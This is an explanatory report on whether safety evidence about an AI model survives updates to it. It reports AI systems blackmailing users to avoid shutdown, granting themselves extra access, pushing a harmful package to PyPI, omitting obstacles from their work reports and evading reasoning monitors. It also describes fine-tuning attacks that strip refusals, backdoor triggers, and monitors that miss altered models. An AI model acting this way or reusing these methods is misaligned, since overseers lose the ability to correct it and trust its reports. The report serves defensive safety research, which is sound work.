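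A developer could avoid changing the model and its watchdog at the same time by keeping the old watchdog for one more release. The old watchdog would not share any faults that the new base model introduced, and the developer already knows how it performed with the predecessor. But it may be too weak to follow what the new model is doing, so the developer should run the old and new watchdogs side by side and investigate the cases where they disagree.

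## Alignment claims: when a model still will not try

Alignment claims are the hardest for a successor to inherit. An update usually has to teach the model something or uncover an ability nobody had seen before it breaks an inability claim. An alignment claim covers a model that already has the ability, so an update only has to change when the model uses it. The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained largely resisted 10,000 steps of training on the subject removed from their data, while five steps made a model with trained refusals answer half of a set of harmful requests.

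### Refusals lost to ten examples

Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported the five-step result in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, then gave the models 330 harmful requests, 30 from each of 11 categories such as malware and fraud. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share that got a 5.

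In one experiment, researchers trained models on ten harmful requests with harmful answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate rose from 1.8% to 88.8%, for less than $0.20, and Llama-2's rose from 0.3% to 50.0%. In another experiment, the ten examples contained nothing harmful. They taught the model that its name was AOA, for "Absolutely Obedient Agent", and showed it cheerfully carrying out innocent requests. When the researchers then addressed GPT-3.5 Turbo as AOA, its harmfulness rate was 87.3%, up from 0% before the training. None of the moderation tools they tried had flagged these examples.

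Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions and answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% with Alpaca and from 4.5% to 23.9% with Dolly. Llama-2's rate rose from below 1% to 16.1% with Alpaca and 12.1% with Dolly. Malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the worst categories, so a test of other subjects could have missed much of the damage.

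The ten-example updates are tiny, whether measured by computing power or number of examples. Both the AOA examples and the everyday instructions would have passed a review of the training data. Yet ten examples changed the harmfulness rate by 0.87. A value of L (the most a risk score can move per unit of change) estimated from capability tests would therefore be far too low for refusals.

These models are from 2023, and developers' own recent updates have had smaller effects. Switching from GPT-5.5 Instant to GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, nearly tripled the share of unacceptable answers to difficult sexual prompts, but that share stayed below 9%.

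Refusals are also only part of alignment. A model that answers a harmful request is too obedient, which is different from setting out to cause harm.

### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning can also make a model misbehave without a harmful request. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that the model then answered questions unrelated to programming by telling users to electrocute themselves, suggesting violence as a way to make quick money, and calling for the end of humanity. This effect is called emergent misalignment.

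*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the misalignment appeared in 20% of answers to eight selected questions and in 6% of answers to 48 questions the researchers had fixed in advance. Most of the effect disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course. A developer who compared the text of the two training sets would have found them almost identical, and one who looked at the subject of the training would have retested the model's programming and perhaps nothing else.

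Turner and colleagues, also in 2025, got the same effect from bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous tips on extreme sports. Domingues and colleagues report that a single rank-one change to the weights, the smallest possible by rank, is enough. Nadaf studied a 14-billion-weight model with a width of 5,120. In a square matrix of that width, 10,240 numbers describe a rank-one change completely, which is less than one number for every million weights in the model.

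By late 2026, researchers had produced emergent misalignment in many models but still disagreed about its cause and how to measure it. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. They tested each model before and after fine-tuning on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy and help with weapons of mass destruction. They left out items on the subject of the training. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers. The controls showed almost no misalignment, so the effect came from the bad answers rather than from fine-tuning on those prompts.

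They also found that two models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment can misbehave in very different ways. A successor that matches its predecessor on a single alignment score may still have become more honest but more abusive.

The size of the effect varies too much for a developer to take a figure from the literature as a bound. Training on risky financial advice raised Llama-3.3-70B's share of misaligned answers from 0.0% to 40.7%, according to *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026). Nadaf trained a smaller model on the insecure code and got rates of only 1.8% to 5.2%. The version of the code presented as course material gave 4.5% to 8.0%, so the contrast Betley and colleagues had found was absent or reversed. These studies used different questions and judges, and other researchers have shown that the rate shifts even when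 two judges score the same answers.

The misbehaviour also varies from question to question. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's activations before fine-tuning to predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. If this works for production models, it could help developers decide which questions to test.

### Traits passed through unrelated data

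The model that learned to favour cats from number sequences, mentioned earlier, is an example of what Cloud and colleagues in 2025 called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Tell a model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and have it continue lists of random numbers.
2. Discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and commas, and keep 10,000 of the rest.
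3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on these lists.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student names cats more often than before, although it has never seen the instruction or the word. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, but for only four animals in the open model Qwen2.5-7B. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) points out that people cannot see the patterns, so reading the training data would reveal nothing. The change is also small in rank, because the open-model experiments used adapters of rank 8.

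Later research suggests that the effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. They trained one student to like wolves with a system prompt identifying it as ChatGPT. With that prompt, 97.9% of its answers to questions about favourite animals and similar topics mentioned wolves. When the prompt identified it as Qwen, 0.9% did. This work offers some reassurance to a developer who trains all the weights, but the wolf result also shows that testers can miss a trait almost completely if they use a different system prompt from the one used in training.

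*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that transfer is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same original model, though it can also happen between different models if the training questions cover many subjects. Successive versions of a product often share an original model, and developers do train new models on the output of old ones. Early in training Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used transcripts from earlier models, which had themselves learned from still earlier ones, according to its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026). Nobody has shown that a harmful trait has passed down such a chain. If one did, predecessor and successor would both have it, and a comparison between them would find no difference.

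### Research models and real updates

Making a model misbehave has proved much easier than giving it a coherent hidden goal. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 describes several attempts. One research model behaved unacceptably in some settings but not in others, which looked more like a general tendency to misbehave than a plan. Models trained to lie about certain subjects readily admitted lying when pressed. Researchers had to use heavy-handed methods to give a model a lasting secret objective, and then train it further to stop it from confessing.

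Anthropic takes this as some evidence that small deviations from its normal training are unlikely to produce coherent or subtle misalignment. But the most capable models in these studies were Claude Sonnet 4 models, and Anthropic had much less confidence that the findings would apply to Mythos Preview.

Developers can also catch some bad training data before it does harm. A key part of Anthropic's training monitor reliably detected all the datasets it was tested on from published studies of emergent misalignment. It also caught about 90% of realistic reward hacks, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task. When a model could rewrite the hacks many times while seeing the monitor's reasoning, about 40% dropped below the level for a severe alert. A monitor that looks for bad behaviour would presumably also let lists of numbers through.

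Adding safe examples to the fine-tuning data can limit the damage. When Qi and colleagues added 100 examples of safe behaviour to 100 harmful ones, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate was 23.0% instead of 91.8%. When they fine-tuned it on the everyday Alpaca instructions, adding 250 safe examples lowered the rate from 31.8% to 21.8%, and adding more did not lower it further. In every case the model remained less safe than before fine-tuning.

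Anthropic uses inoculation prompting, which means telling the model in the training prompt that a certain shortcut is allowed, so that the model is less likely to learn a general disregard for rules from taking it. Nadaf prevented emergent misalignment entirely by blocking certain patterns of activation during training, but the model then failed to learn the narrow behaviour as well. Domingues and colleagues cite evidence that some methods only hide the problem, leaving a model that passes standard tests but misbehaves when the context resembles its training.

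Research datasets usually consist entirely of bad examples, while a real update would contain a few among many good ones. The good examples should weaken any broad misalignment, but spreading the bad ones across subjects may not. In Nadaf's experiments, dividing a fixed amount of bad data among four subjects increased broad misalignment.

Results from one developer, Anthropic, suggest that real updates change models' behavior, but in smaller and more mixed ways than the experiments do. In its automated audit, Mythos 5.1 behaved slightly worse overall than Opus 5 but better than Mythos 5. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 cooperated with misuse somewhat more readily than Opus 5, but was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints or falsely report that it had finished a task.

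Some changes also surprised Anthropic. When the company first used Mythos Preview internally, it did not know how much risk the model posed. Mythos Preview sometimes took actions such as giving itself more access when something blocked its work. Anthropic attributes this mainly to accidental generalisation, which it would not expect to see directly in the training data. According to a news report on Webull, Mythos 5 later learned some undesirable behaviours because of a data bug, when it was only supposed to learn to flag them, and Anthropic fixed this during training.

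The two parts of an alignment claim, everyday good conduct and the absence of hidden goals, differ in how well they survive an update. An update can easily change everyday conduct, but testers can usually see the change. A small update probably won't create a coherent hidden goal, but if it did, testers might not find it. The case for inheriting the belief that a model has no hidden goals therefore depends on how unlikely such goals are to arise.

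### The continuity argument

Developers argue for this by pointing to earlier models. Written out, the continuity argument has four steps:

1. People have used the predecessor widely, including for high-stakes work.
2. If it had been pursuing harmful goals, someone would probably have noticed signs of this.
3. Nobody has, so the way the developer trains models probably doesn't produce such goals.
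4. The developer trained the successor in a similar way, and it is not much more capable, so it probably doesn't have such goals either.

Whether the alignment argument applies to an updated model depends on how similar its training is to its predecessor's. The argument can apply to a successor with new pretraining, even though the two models share no weights, but it may not apply to a patch that barely changes the weights if the patch uses a new kind of data. Anthropic warns that small amounts of fine-tuning can significantly affect alignment.

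How much a clean record proves depends on how likely a bad model would be to give itself away. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model trained this way has harmful goals, and such a model would show warning signs 90% of the time. After a clean record, the chance falls to

(0.05 × 0.10) / (0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95) ≈ 0.5%

If such a model would show signs only 10% of the time, the chance is still about 4.5%, hardly lower than before.

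The inference from old models to the new one is even weaker if it relies on how many earlier models had no harmful goals. Even if a developer knew that ten earlier models had none, it could be 95% confident only that its training produces such goals less than about 26% of the time. The developer therefore needs a reason to expect the next model to be like the earlier ones, such as evidence that none of the training tasks reward seeking power.

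The research organisation METR made a similar point in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which examined the case for Opus 4.6. It judged that the model differed too much from Opus 4.5 for the older model's behaviour to give strong assurance, and asked for experiments showing that past changes of similar size had not affected alignment. METR classed this as a minor issue and agreed that the overall risk was very low. But its confidence rested partly on Opus 4.6's own record, since people had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

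A model can also lose its clean record. In one incident, Mythos 5 worked hard to get a harmful software package onto PyPI, the main public source of add-on code for the Python programming language. It repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation, but Anthropic found that it still took offensive actions when the transcript was edited to make a simulation less plausible. Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in August 2026, and Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that it cited recent cybersecurity incidents. After such an incident, the continuity argument counts against a similarly trained successor, and a developer should assume the successor has the same fault until tests show otherwise.

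### Poisoned data, shared faults and patient models

Models trained in similar ways may have different goals if someone has tampered with the training data. Anthropic says it cannot definitively rule out that poisoned data could substantially change a model's alignment, even if the model's abilities and the training methods stay the same.

Qi and colleagues show how little such a change might affect test results. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples whose requests ended in three "magic words", along with 100 examples of refusing harmful requests without those words. On 330 harmful requests without the magic words, the new model gave 14 harmful answers (4.2%) and the original gave 6 (1.8%), a difference that is not statistically significant if the two sets of answers are independent (p ≈ 0.07). With the magic words, the new model's rate was 63.3%. The continuity argument concerns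 goals that arise by accident, so it does not cover deliberate changes like this one. The developer needs to know where all the new data came from and who could have altered them.

A fault shared by both versions is harder to notice because it makes them look more alike. In about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes, an error gave the scoring software access to the model's private reasoning. Such training can teach a model to keep incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning, although Anthropic doesn't know whether it had much effect here. The same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an earlier error that had also exposed some of Opus 4.6's reasoning. Webull reports that at least 2.7% of episodes were affected in the later models Fable 5 and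 Mythos 5.

A comparison of these models would have shown continuity, and the error could also have weakened one way of checking that continuity. Part of the evidence for a clean record comes from reading the models' written reasoning. If several versions had learned to leave things out of that reasoning, their records would all look cleaner than they should.

When several versions share a fault, the developer still has to find out how each one got it. Gong and colleagues caution that similar failures in a model's descendants do not prove that one version passed the failure to the next. If the cause is an error in the training software, removing the old model's transcripts from the data will not fix the new one.

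The most difficult case is a model that has harmful goals but behaves well because it expects to be caught. A weaker model might not attempt a harmful action because it would fail, while a stronger successor with the same goals might attempt it. In this case, an aligned predecessor and a misaligned one would both behave well, so the predecessor's good behaviour is not evidence either way.

Anthropic replies that a model no more capable than Opus 4.6 would be very unlikely to follow such a strategy without an earlier failure revealing it. This is a claim that the model is unable to conceal the strategy, so the alignment claim holds only as long as that inability does. METR was uncertain whether Opus 4.6 could hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. On SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model tries to complete a secret task without attracting attention, Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8%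 of the time when it reasoned at length, while earlier models almost never succeeded. That rate is still low, but a developer that relies on the continuity argument has to measure the ability to conceal again for each more capable model.

A model could also be dangerous in only a few situations. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report separates misalignment that appears across a broad range of inputs from misalignment that depends on context. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that the context could be that the model is confident nobody is testing it, or that it has a lot to gain. Such a model might misbehave in a tiny share of conversations and still be very dangerous.

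### Which alignment claims a successor can inherit

An alignment claim is local if it names the requests, the setting and the behaviour, for example "with this system prompt, the model refuses at least 98% of these requests for malware". A successor can reasonably inherit such a claim if the update leaves the weights and the system prompt alone, and nothing else in the setting affects those requests. It can also inherit the claim after mild compression if the predecessor met it by a wide margin and the output probabilities on those requests hardly changed, but the developer has to run the successor on the requests to measure that change. Most alignment claims local enough to inherit are easy to retest, and the developer should retest them after any fine-tuning.

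Many local claims about a model's behavior do not establish a general one. In 2025 researchers reported that models from across the industry sometimes blackmailed a user in simulated scenarios to avoid being shut down. Anthropic spent several months developing a remedy for its own models. In a follow-up, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe four other failures in frontier models, including covertly changing code and helping users commit fraud. A model could do any of these things and still meet the claim that it does not blackmail users.

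The table shows what a developer can keep after a small update that involves fine-tuning.

| Claim | What the successor can inherit | What the developer must check afresh |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses a stated share of listed requests | The requests and the required rate | The rate, with the system prompts that users will get |
| The training tasks do not reward seeking power | The review of unchanged tasks | Every new or altered task |
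| The model behaves well on subjects outside the update | The test design | Each kind of misbehaviour separately, across many subjects |
| No hidden trigger makes the model misbehave | Records of where the old data came from | The origin of the new data, and the model itself for signs of a trigger |
| The model has no coherent hidden goal | An initial expectation that this is unlikely, if training and capability have barely changed | Whether the model could hide such a goal, with a full alignment assessment if it has become more capable |

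Suppose a developer fine-tunes its model on 2,000 customer-service replies to make it more polite. It can keep its review of the old training tasks and, if the model's abilities are unchanged, most of its confidence that the model has no hidden goals. It should rerun the refusal tests, because fine-tuning on everyday instructions weakened refusals in the 2023 experiments, and test the model with questions unrelated to customer service. If another model wrote the replies, the developer should also find out which model and what instructions it had, because the replies may not show this.

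## Arguments from internals and arguments from behaviour

Most evidence about whether an update has harmed a model comes from its behaviour, meaning what it does on chosen inputs or in use. But a model that hides its goals could keep behaving well through any number of updates, so developers also look for internal evidence in the model's weights, its activations or the features that researchers extract from them. Both kinds of evidence can support a safety claim about one version, but they carry over to the next version in different ways.

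### What an update does to each kind of evidence

A behavioural test result applies to one set of weights and the inputs the testers tried, so strictly speaking it no longer holds after any change to the weights. But a prompt is only text, so the developer can give the successor the same test, usually with little effort, and the score will drop if the successor behaves worse on it. Internal evidence could cover some inputs that testers would never try, such as prompts containing the "magic words" in Qi and colleagues' experiment. If a recognisable pattern appears in the activations whenever the model is about to misbehave, a detector for that pattern might work even when the trigger is unknown.

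Researchers have built such detectors for "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to behave normally until they meet a trigger. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, describes how MacDiarmid and colleagues subtracted a model's average activations on one prompt from those on a contrasting prompt. This gave a direction in activation space that revealed when the trigger was present. Directions found in one sleeper agent also worked on others with different hidden goals if both agents were trained from the same base model (the model produced by pretraining), but not if their base models differed.

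An update to the model can make such a detector less accurate, as with the probe that reads Sonnet's activations. The detector still produces a score for every input, but a developer can't tell from a low score alone whether nothing is wrong or the detector no longer works.

Developers can argue from internals in three ways:

1. A readout argument relies on a tool that detects some property in the predecessor's activations, such as deception, and still detects it in the successor's.
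2. An absence argument relies on a comparison of the two models' features that found no dangerous new feature.
3. A structure argument relies on a component that the update left unchanged, and infers that it still does what it did before.

### Readout: using the old probe on the new model

The usual tool for a readout argument is a probe. To build one, a researcher runs the model on a few hundred labelled prompts and records the activations at one layer, typically several thousand numbers per prompt. A simple classifier then learns a weight for each number. For activations x, weights w and an offset b, it calculates

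score = w · x + b

and flags the prompt if the score exceeds a threshold.

Tsatsos tested how well probes that detect harmful requests work after a model is updated. He trained the probes on four base models, using 450 prompts in which alarming words appear in both harmless and harmful requests, such as how to kill a Python process and how to kill a person. He then applied each probe unchanged to two successors of its base model: the developer's chat model and a reasoning model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1.

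He measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a random harmful prompt gets a higher score than a random harmless one. On the base models, the AUC was between 0.88 and 0.93. On the successors, it changed by −0.011 to +0.027, and on prompts from other sources by −0.015 to +0.053. The direction separating harmful from harmless prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°, but the size of the rotation did not predict the change in accuracy. A likely reason is that the score depends only on movement along w, and in a space with thousands of dimensions, much of a rotation can be in directions that don't affect the score.

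This is encouraging, because these successors went through much more training than a small patch would involve. But it does not establish equivalence, since the intervals allow for a drop in AUC of up to 0.045, and Tsatsos warns that the intervals are too narrow. He also left out models trained only by reinforcement learning, because the available ones had hardly changed.

A probe can also keep its AUC after an update but miss many more harmful prompts. Suppose its scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, averaging 2 for harmful prompts and −2 for harmless ones, and it raises an alarm when a score is above 0. It catches about 98% of harmful prompts. If an update lowers every score by 2, the AUC stays the same because the order of the scores does, but the probe now catches only 50%. False alarms almost disappear as well, so someone reading the alarm log might think the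 new model was receiving fewer harmful requests.

In Tsatsos's data, the scores of some harmless prompts shifted in the other direction. At the default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of prompts that sounded harmful but weren't, and the same probes flagged 38% to 68% on the reasoning models. A threshold that caught 90% of the harmful prompts in the original set caught only 19% to 34% of those in another. A developer that keeps an old probe therefore has to reset its threshold using prompts like those the successor will receive.

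Good transfer doesn't show that a probe detects the right thing. On the second set of prompts, the probes' AUC was only 0.03 to 0.20 higher than that of a text-only classifier. A probe that responds mainly to alarming words will probably transfer to every successor, but it is poor evidence about what a model intends.

The developer also has to keep the probe's scores out of training. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that when training penalised a model according to a fixed probe, the model's activations shifted across the probe's boundary, but newly fitted probes could still detect harmful content.

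To support a readout argument, the developer should test the old probe on fresh labelled examples from the successor. This is fairly easy for harmful requests, because people can label them. For deception, the developer needs cases where it knows the successor is deceiving someone. It can instruct the model to lie or train a copy to do so, but a probe that works on those cases might not work on deception that arose by accident.

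### Absence: looking for new features

A probe finds only the property it was trained to find. An absence argument needs something closer to an inventory of what the model represents, and individual neurons don't provide one, because a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and spreads each concept over many of them. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the concepts again:

1. Researchers run the model on a large amount of text and record the activations at one layer.
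2. An encoder converts each set of activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero.
3. A decoder assigns a direction in activation space to each position in the list. It multiplies each direction by the number at its position and adds up the results to rebuild the original activations.
4. Training makes the rebuilt activations as accurate as possible while keeping most of the list at zero.
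5. Researchers look at the texts that produce the largest number at each position and try to name what they have in common.

Each position, with its direction, is a feature. One feature might be active on recipes and another on requests for weapons.

In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) fitted autoencoders to base models and used them on the chat models derived from those base models. On Mistral-7B, replacing the chat model's activations with versions rebuilt by the base model's autoencoder preserved 98.85% of its performance at predicting text, according to Tsatsos, compared with 99.01% for an autoencoder fitted to the chat model itself. But the method failed on Gemma v1 2B, whose chat version had weights unusually different from the base model's. It also failed on a few unusually large activations, mostly at the start of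 a text or a new line. These made up less than 1% of activations, but they disrupted later layers so much that Kissane and colleagues excluded them from most measurements.

Refitting the autoencoder to the Mistral chat model solved the problem with large activations and took 5 million tokens, compared with 800 million to fit one from scratch. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* also found that transfer depends on the model and the fine-tuning. How accurately an autoencoder rebuilds activations is a weak test of safety, because the accuracy is averaged over ordinary text and a feature that matters only in rare situations barely affects the average.

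The researchers who proposed looking for differences between two models' internals hoped it would make safety reviews shorter. Programmers review a new version of a program by reading the lines that changed, and an auditor might do the same with a model. According to Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, a team at OpenAI first described this problem in 2018. Lindsey and colleagues' own tool, the crosscoder, is an autoencoder fitted to both models at once:

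1. Both models process the same text, and researchers record the activations of each.
2. One encoder reads both sets of activations and produces a single list of feature strengths.
3. Two decoders rebuild the two sets, so every feature has one direction in the old model and one in the new.
4. Researchers compare the lengths of the two directions. If the old direction has a length near zero and the new one doesn't, the feature appears to be new.

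The comparison usually puts each feature on a scale from 0 to 1:

½ × (1 + (new length − old length) / larger length)

A feature scores 0.5 if its lengths in the old and new models are equal. If its length is 0.1 in the old model and 2 in the new one, it scores 0.975, and researchers would count it as exclusive to the new model.

Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model using a million features. Between four and five thousand were exclusive to each model, so an auditor would have had to examine less than 1% of the total. But most of the exclusive features had no obvious meaning. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, found that exclusive features tend to activate often and on unrelated things. In the Sonnet comparison, a few thousand of the shared features pointed in quite different directions in the two models. Lindsey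 and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model was using an old concept in a new way, a change that a list of exclusive features would not show.

Many exclusive features are not really exclusive either. The original crosscoder keeps its list sparse by penalising the length of each direction. In a simplified case where a feature's strength is 1, its true contribution to the old model is c, and the crosscoder gives it a length d, the cost is

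(c − d)² + λd

where λ sets the size of the penalty. The cost is lowest at d = c − λ/2, or at zero if c is smaller than λ/2. If λ is 0.5, a feature that contributes 1.0 to the new model gets a length of 0.75 there. If it contributes 0.2 to the old model, it gets a length of zero there and looks new, although the old model had it all along.

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) found this error in a comparison of Gemma 2 2B with its chat version. It also found features that looked new only because the crosscoder had represented the same concept in the old model by a different combination of features. The two errors accounted for most of the 3,176 features that the original method had labelled as exclusive to the chat model. A variant called BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest features in each batch of text and doesn't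 penalise length, largely avoided both errors. The features it labelled as exclusive to the chat model were much easier to interpret, and included several related to refusals, one for false statements by the user and one for personal questions to the model.

For an absence argument, the danger is that the crosscoder misses a new feature. Wrongly labelling a feature as new only wastes an auditor's time. Minder and colleagues measured how much of the difference between the two models their features captured by adding the chat model's features to the base model's activations and passing the result through the rest of the chat model. This closed 78% of the gap in output probabilities over the first nine tokens of an answer, but only 59% over whole answers. Over whole answers, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct mattered at least as much as the features. A finding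 of no dangerous new features therefore covers only part of the difference between the models. These results come from one layer of a small model.

Even a complete list of new features would miss a dangerous change in how the model uses old ones. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a newly learned feature from an existing one that now activates in different situations. Emergent misalignment seems to involve such changes. In 2025 Wang and colleagues found features that control the misbehaviour, and Nadaf concluded that the training that causes it draws on an activation pattern the model already had. Ordinary fine-tuning also changes how a model uses its features. Tsatsos cites work by Galichin and colleagues in which base-model features stayed relevant after chat training but activated in different patterns.

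An absence argument should therefore also compare how strongly and how often known dangerous features are active in the two models on the same inputs. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues make it easier to see how each feature changes by further training an autoencoder that was fitted before fine-tuning.

The argument is weakest for a successor with new pretraining or a new design. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compared a model that uses its whole network for every token with one that uses only selected parts. Its method accounted for about 87% of the variation in activations, but the paper concluded that the method still needs significant changes before it can compare such different designs well.

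### Structure: components that did not change

A structure argument starts from the fact that a component's weights are the same in both versions. A developer can confirm this exactly, but it doesn't follow that the component still does its job. Suppose one layer produces a harm signal, and a later component triggers a refusal if the signal exceeds 5. For a certain dangerous request, the signal is 6 and the model refuses. An update to the earlier layer then lowers the signal to 4. The later component hasn't changed, but it no longer triggers a refusal, so the model answers the request. Ariane 5 failed in the same way, when unchanged software received a value larger than it could handle.

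The component's output could also stay the same while later layers use it differently. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six open base models with their post-trained versions to find out whether post-training changes what a model represents or how it uses that representation to answer. In one experiment, the models judged whether statements were true, including some that contained "not". Probes could tell from every model's internals whether a statement was true, with near-perfect accuracy, but several base models answered poorly until post-training corrected them.

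In another experiment, the models judged whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. Probes distinguished the two well, but the models' answers did not, and post-training made the answers worse on average. In two models with intermediate versions available, Laubrock then joined the lower layers of one version to the upper layers of another. The weights responsible for the change were in the lower layers, so freezing the upper layers would not have prevented it.

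Laubrock also fine-tuned models on ordinary data plus 2,000 correctly labelled news texts. The models then became better at judging newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but they tended to rate the AI's chat messages as more human than the students'. The probes' readings of the texts changed little, so the same information in the model led to better answers on some kinds of text and reversed answers on another.

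To support a structure argument, the developer has to show that the component still receives inputs in the range it handled before and that the rest of the model uses its output in the same way. This is practical for a separate classifier that reads only text. For a component inside a large model, it is much harder than checking that some weights are the same.

### A scanner for altered safety training

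Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, offers a fair test of how far internal evidence can replace behavioural tests. The paper introduces AMS, a scanner that checks in under a minute whether someone has removed or altered an open model's safety training. For each of three safety concepts, it uses 16 pairs of similar prompts, such as a request to build an explosive device and a request to build a birdhouse. It then measures how far apart the two groups are in the model's activations:

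separation = difference between the group averages / typical spread within a group

A model passes the first check if its separation is above 3.5. A second check compares the model with a trusted reference version. The two versions' directions must have a cosine similarity above 0.8 (1 means identical), and the separation must not have changed by more than 20%.

Messenger ran the scanner on 14 models, half of them ordinary chat models and the rest base models or altered versions. He set the pass marks using 13 of them, classified the remaining one, and repeated this for each model. The scanner classified 10 of the 14 correctly. It reliably recognised models without safety training, whose separation on harmful content was below 1.4. One of the four results counted as errors was arguably correct, because the scanner flagged Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, which was labelled safe but complied with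 95% of harmful requests in a behavioural test.

A much more serious error involved DarkIdol, an "uncensored" version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its separation was 5.45, close to the original's 5.67, and its direction had barely changed, yet it complied with 97% of harmful requests, compared with 57% for the original. Messenger searched the layers from 20% to 90% of the way through the network and found none that revealed the change, although a behavioural test with only 20 requests did. The fine-tuning may have preserved the model's ability to distinguish harmful requests while changing how it responded to them, which would fit Laubrock's findings.

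A version of Gemma 2 9B edited to stop it refusing also passed the first check. Its separation was 4.54, compared with 4.66 for the original, but its compliance rose from 5% to 100%. Messenger counts it as caught by the second check because the similarity fell to 0.70 at some layers. But at the layer the scanner would normally use, the similarity was 0.83 and the separation changed by about 15%, so the model would have met both limits.

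A stricter limit might not help, because a similarity of 0.83 corresponds to a rotation of about 34°. In Tsatsos's experiments, a similar direction rotated by 31° to 35° during the training of reasoning models, and the probes still worked. The two studies used different models and prompts, so the angles are not strictly comparable, but the results suggest that no limit on rotation alone would separate ordinary updates from ones that remove a model's refusals.

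The scanner's results were steadier under quantization. Storing Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at 4 or 8 bits per weight changed the model's separation by at most 4.4%. But DarkIdol's separation was almost as stable, so a stable separation can't replace a test of refusals.

### When the successor suspects a test more often

DarkIdol could be detected from its behaviour because it did not conceal that behaviour. Behavioural comparisons are less reliable if a model acts differently when it detects signs of a test, especially if the successor detects them more often than its predecessor did.

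Suppose both versions behave perfectly whenever they suspect a test. The predecessor suspects half of the test episodes and misbehaves in 5% of the others, so testers see misbehaviour in 2.5% of episodes. The successor suspects three-quarters of the episodes and misbehaves in 10% of the others. Testers again see

0.25 × 10% = 2.5%

The two versions get identical scores, although the successor misbehaves twice as often when it believes a situation is real. If the developer knew how often each version suspected a test, it could divide each score by the share of unsuspected episodes and recover the rates of 5% and 10%. This becomes impractical when a model suspects nearly every episode. If it suspects 990 of 1,000, only ten are informative, which is too few to rule out even frequent misbehaviour.

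Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, an outside evaluator, Apollo Research, tested the model and found low rates of misbehaviour. The news site Transformer quotes Apollo as saying that, because the model recognised tests more often, the low rates were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment. OpenAI later added to its system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability and that readers should weigh it alongside the findings on test awareness.

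Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, followed in November. In the passages that thezvi quotes, OpenAI reports that it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but showed more signs of test awareness. It was also more likely to omit known obstacles from its reports on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The similar scores are compatible with a successor that is better, worse or much the same, so they can't support inheritance without a measurement of how each version behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. thezvi concludes from the similar scores that OpenAI is losing ground, which may be right, but the scores alone don't show it.

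Suspicion of being tested can rise and fall even between versions of one model. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) describes a model that, when researchers asked, called nearly every episode an evaluation. Further training on documents and examples sharply reduced this rate, and reinforcement learning raised it again. A model's unprompted remarks can be a poor guide to this suspicion. In one of the paper's settings, the original model raised the possibility of a test on its own in only 1 of 144 episodes.

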